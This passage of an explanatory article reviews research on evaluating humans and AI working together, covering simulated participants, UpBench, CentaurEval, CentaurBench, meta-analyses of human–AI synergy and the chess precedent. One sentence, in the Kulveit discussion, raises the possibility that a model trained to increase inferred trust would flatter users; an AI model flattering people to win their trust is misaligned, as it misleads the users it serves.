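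The human-alone score is especially hard to measure reliably because participants who are supposed to work without AI may use it anyway. Drug trials rarely have this problem because patients can't easily get the drug elsewhere. Researchers can block websites, hand out restricted laptops, or let people admit to cheating afterwards without penalty. *Cyborg evals*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes dropping the unaided group and comparing people who use the current generation of AI with people who use the next one.

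That approach doesn't measure the uplift over the human alone, but it can still rank models, because a ranking needs only the team scores. It also lets evaluators hide which model each participant has. In a comparison between AI and no AI, participants know which group they are in, and their expectations may affect how well they do.

### Real and simulated participants

Simulated participants would make centaur evaluations much cheaper and easier to repeat. *CentaurBench*, for example, uses a weaker AI model in place of the human worker. But Haupt and Brynjolfsson warn that researchers do not yet have widely trusted simulators.

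Zhou and colleagues measured the problem by running the same 165 τ-bench tasks with people and with 31 simulators playing the customer. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% of the time with simulators. Most general-purpose simulators made the agent look better than it was. They tended to give all the needed information at once and rarely lost patience. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite and only 1% were short, compared with 15.3% and 29% of people's messages. More capable models were not reliably more realistic.

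The choice of simulator also affects the score. When Seshadri and colleagues changed only the model playing the customer, the agent's success rate moved from 67.0% to 75.9%. Simulated customers underestimated the agent's success with real people on some tasks and overestimated it on others. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of American participants on tasks where it had failed in all five simulated runs, but with only 39.0% on tasks where it had succeeded in three of the five. Five runs are few, so chance probably explains part of these gaps.

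A simulator could inflate every model's score equally and still rank the models correctly. Zhou and colleagues used a single agent in their main comparison, so their results don't rule this out.

Training a simulator on human data may help. When Chang and colleagues trained one on some of their conversations, the correlation between its estimates and real users' accuracy rose by more than 20 points on questions it had not seen. Zhou and colleagues only told a simulator to behave more like the people in their study. Some of its habits became more human, but its overall realism score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

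Even a simulator that matches past results may fail on a new model. Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?* examined thousands of past experiments and found that some methods could recover the true effects after adjusting the AI's predictions to human data. But these methods rely on assumptions that researchers cannot check for something new, such as an AI model that changes how people work. The more it differs from what came before, the less plausible the assumptions become.

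Zhou and colleagues therefore recommend using simulators for broad comparisons and having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from every field in the test. The researchers would then report whether the models ranked in the same order with people as with simulators.

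## How was the paper received, and what have later tests found?

Haupt and Brynjolfsson's paper has received a modest response. A few researchers cite it in passing, at least one group has built a test based on its idea, and another has written a position paper arguing for much the same thing. Nobody appears to have published an extended rebuttal. Experiments on human–AI teams present a harder challenge to the paper, because the teams often do worse than the AI alone.

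### Two citations and an ally

In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), four economists from the Brookings Institution and the US Federal Reserve Board, ask whether generative AI will have a lasting effect on productivity growth, as electricity did. Their only sentence on Haupt and Brynjolfsson's paper is in a footnote, where they note that researchers disagree about how much benchmarks reveal about practical work and cite the paper for the view that testing humans and AI together would help. They don't discuss its claim that benchmarks steer what developers build.

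*UpBench* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also mentions the paper briefly, but its experiment includes people. The researchers work for Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers, which has an interest in showing that human experts add value. They took 322 fairly simple jobs that clients had posted and paid for, and had experienced freelancers write 5 to 20 criteria for judging each one. An AI agent attempted every job. When it failed, a freelancer could explain what was wrong and the agent tried again. One round of feedback raised the share of jobs completed from 39.8% to 51.2% for Claude Sonnet 4, from 19.9% to 32.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 19.6% to 33.5% for GPT-5.

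These gains probably overstate the value of the human partner. Only failed jobs got a second attempt, so the completion rate could rise but not fall. The comparison is also between a first attempt without feedback and a second attempt with it, so it can't separate the value of the advice from the value of trying again. And the freelancers gave feedback on the same criteria that decided the grade, so their role was closer to grading the work than to sharing it.

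Kulveit and colleagues come closest to the paper's view in a position paper they presented at ICML in 2026. They agree that benchmarks testing AI alone push developers toward replacing people, and that researchers should test teams. They describe their disagreement with Haupt and Brynjolfsson as one of emphasis. Haupt and Brynjolfsson want an economy in which human labour remains relevant. Kulveit and colleagues also want the tests to make AI systems better at cooperating, whatever happens to jobs.

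The difference affects what a test should measure. Haupt and Brynjolfsson's production function has a single output, the team's score. Kulveit and colleagues would also measure the effects on the person, including how much she learns, how hard she has to think, whether she relies on the AI at the right times and whether she feels in control. They would measure the collaboration too, for example by how well the pair recovers from a misunderstanding. Two models with the same joint score could rank differently if one explains its corrections to a trainee and the other rewrites her text without explanation.

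Their broader aim also makes their case depend less on labour economics. If employers use augmenting software to cut jobs anyway, Haupt and Brynjolfsson lose much of their motive, but there is still reason to want an AI that asks when it is unsure.

Researchers in human–computer interaction study trust and mental effort using questionnaires, trained observers and people who think aloud as they work. Kulveit and colleagues argue that none of these methods would work for a leaderboard with hundreds of remote and often anonymous entries. Evaluators would have to infer trust from session logs and check those inferences before anyone trained a model to increase inferred trust. Otherwise, a developer might raise users' apparent trust by making the model flatter them.

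### Programmers with and without AI

Luo and colleagues built *CentaurEval* partly to answer Haupt and Brynjolfsson's call for ways to measure what the human contributes. They recruited 45 computer science students and recent graduates who regularly used AI for programming. Each person attempted four tasks, two alone and two with the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, with an hour per task. This within-subject design compares each person's results with and without AI. They varied the order and used each problem equally often in both conditions. Copilot, running Claude Sonnet 4, also attempted 450 versions of the tasks by itself.

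| Share of attempts that passed every test | Human alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 36.7% | 1.3% | 43.3% |
| Medium | 13.3% | 0.7% | 26.7% |
| Hard | 6.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% |
| All tasks | 18.89% | 0.67% | 31.11% |

With 90 attempts in each human condition, people solved 17 tasks alone and 28 with AI. To check that this was not luck, Luo and colleagues used a sign test, which counts how many paired comparisons came out better with AI and how many came out worse, and ignores ties. They report p = 0.00739, which fits a split of 13 better and 2 worse. If AI made no difference, the chance of a split at least that uneven in either direction would be

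2 × (1 + 15 + 105) / 2¹⁵ ≈ 0.0074

So the gain is unlikely to be due to chance, although most comparisons were apparently ties. It was largest on the hard tasks, where people solved 2 of 30 alone and 7 of 30 with AI.

The team's lead over the AI is much less informative, because Luo and colleagues included a type of problem only if AI almost always failed it. They required that a widely used commercial model solve no more than one of 20 versions, and that each of the leading models they checked solve no more than one in ten. They also added repetitive work and unfamiliar algorithms to slow down people working without AI, so part of the team's advantage over humans was built in too. They could not guarantee that a person and an AI would make up for each other's weaknesses, and the pair still failed in 69% of joint attempts.

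The AI also used less computing when it worked alone, about 0.5 million tokens per task compared with 2.2 million when a person was involved. More computing probably would not have closed the gap, since ten attempts at each task raised the AI's pass rate only to 3.11%. A better model might have closed it. Copilot offered all five of the study's models in July 2025, and newer models may solve many of these tasks alone.

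About half of the participants (51%) said they had switched to a fundamentally different approach that the AI proposed. This does not fully fit the usual picture, in which a person plans and a machine carries out the plan, or Licklider's expectation that the ideas would come from the human.

### A test with no people in it

*CentaurBench*, which Wongchamcharoen, Gulati and colleagues released in August 2026, compares automation with assistance on seven realistic work tasks. In the automation condition, a model does the task itself, while in the assistance condition it writes guidance for a weaker AI model, the "worker", which then does the task. A panel of AI judges compares the results in pairs without knowing which model was involved. The team repeated the whole procedure ten times.

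The two rankings were only modestly correlated. On five of the seven tasks, the model best at doing the work was not the best at helping with it. On three tasks, the worker did better with no guidance than with guidance from any of the models, and only one model's guidance was better than none on average.

This supports Haupt and Brynjolfsson's claim that a model's solo score poorly predicts how well it helps others. But, as with other simulated participants, the results may not apply to human workers. A person can skim long instructions, ignore bad advice or ask what a sentence means, while a weak model may follow even very bad advice. A person may also know things about the job that no model does. So *CentaurBench* can show that doing a task and helping someone else do it are different abilities in AI models, but it can't show which model an accountant or a nurse should use.

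### Do teams usually do better?

Haupt and Brynjolfsson's proposal is most attractive if people and AI achieve more together than either could separately. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, tested this by combining 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They expressed each result as Hedges' g, which is roughly

g = (team's average − comparison average) / standard deviation

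If scores vary between people with a standard deviation of 20 points, a g of 0.5 means a 10-point advantage.

On average, teams of humans and AI did much better than humans alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the human or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

The average combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI at a task, the team outperformed both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the team did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a study that used the same design for different tasks. In classifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the team 90%. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the team 69%. The results probably differ because people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong.

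Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI, and most asked people to choose from a list of options. Teams did better on tasks where people created something, such as a text or an image, though the gain was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Vaccaro and colleagues suggested that generative AI might do well on such creative tasks.

In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) looked only at generative AI, and had AI agents find the studies, extract the numbers and combine them. Human-AI teams again did better than humans alone (g = 0.53), but worse than the better of the human or the AI alone (g = −0.35, with an interval from −0.52 to −0.18). The agents may have missed or misread studies, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Their 2024 analysis, done by hand, offers some reassurance because it reached a similar result from almost entirely different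 studies. The newer analysis includes only peer-reviewed experiments, so it probably covers few of the newest models.

In the newer analysis, 171 of the 1,955 results (about 9%) include a score for the AI alone. The rest can show whether people did better with AI, but not whether people and AI together did better than the AI alone. This is a strong argument for Haupt and Brynjolfsson's advice to report scores for people alone, AI alone, and both together.

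Results differed enormously between experiments, so the averages do not mean that teamwork has to fail. Teams did better when the human and the AI handled different parts of the task, although that comparison was exploratory and experiments that divide the work may differ in other ways. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analyses the 74 papers behind the 2024 study and suggests that results may also have been poor because most of the experiments gave people little chance to learn when to trust the AI. It found tentative evidence that synergy was higher when participants were told whether their answers were right. Explanations from the AI were associated with positive synergy when people also got this feedback, and with negative synergy when they did not. A centaur evaluation that gives people one hour with an unfamiliar model could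 therefore underestimate what they would achieve after a month.

### Will the human partner become redundant?

If teams lose when the AI is the stronger partner, better AI could make the human partner useless or even harmful to the team. Chess is the usual precedent. According to Business Insider's *Humans Are On The Verge Of Losing One Of Their Last Big Advantages Over Computers*, the computer scientist Kenneth Regan found that centaurs had played many of the best chess games of all time, but that computers were overtaking them. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, quoted in the LessWrong post *Gwern about centaurs*, drew the general lesson that no useful combination of human and machine will last more than ten years, because the human will soon be only a liability.

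One reader replied that chess is a poor guide to the rest of life, since the players have few options and can see everything that matters. Gwern answered that Kasparov and the economist Tyler Cowen had been happy to generalise from chess while centaurs were winning. That is a fair complaint about them, but it doesn't show that chess is a good guide. Everyone agrees on what counts as winning in chess, whereas even the most capable kitchen designer has to ask a client what she wants. Haupt and Brynjolfsson expect centaurs to be especially useful in such cases, where success depends on the person's own situation.

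Even in chess, the human contribution changed before it disappeared. Krakowski and colleagues compared the same players in ordinary, centaur and engine-only tournaments. They found that traditional chess skill no longer gave players an advantage when they worked with AI, but new and lasting differences appeared in how well they worked with the engines.

In principle, a team should never score lower than the AI alone, because the person could accept every answer the AI gives. In the hotel-review experiment, people must have overruled the AI more often when it was right than when it was wrong. Better training might prevent such mistakes, but people who learn to always agree with the AI would not improve on its score.

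The evidence so far cannot show how quickly this is happening. Human-AI teams fell further short of the better partner working alone in the 2026 analysis than in the 2024 one, but the confidence intervals overlap and the studies covered different tasks.

The best reply to the redundancy objection is that a joint test would measure how redundant people have become, by comparing the joint score with the AI's score alone. In the invented example above, Model B gained 25 points from its human partner. If its successor scored 84 alone and 85 with a person, the person would add only one point. Luo and colleagues make a similar point about *CentaurEval*: whether a task needs a human depends on the model, so repeating the test could show how the set of tasks that need one changes.

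This works only if the tasks stay the same. If the designers replace every task that a new model can solve alone with one that it fails, the human partner will look essential in every edition of the test, even if the share of real work that needs a person is shrinking. And if the test did show that people had become redundant, it would give employers a reason to remove them, which is the opposite of what Haupt and Brynjolfsson hope for.

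### Has practice changed?

According to their project page, Haupt and Brynjolfsson were still preparing their own centaur evaluations in mid-November 2026, sixteen months after they presented the paper.

Kulveit and colleagues want developers to publish team results alongside solo benchmarks whenever they release a model. Anthropic led its June 2026 announcement of Claude Fable 5 with the claim that the model was "state-of-the-art on nearly all tested benchmarks of AI capability".

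Anthropic also publishes data on how people use its models, which come closer to what Kulveit and colleagues have in mind. An automated classifier judged that the model was augmenting the user in 52% of tasks, up from 47% in 2025. The company also reports how long a task people can complete successfully with the model. Kulveit and colleagues regard this as an implicit measure of a human–AI team, because users choose suitable tasks, correct mistakes and steer the work. But the data can't show whether either partner made the other better, because users pick their own tasks and nobody records how the user or the model would have done alone.
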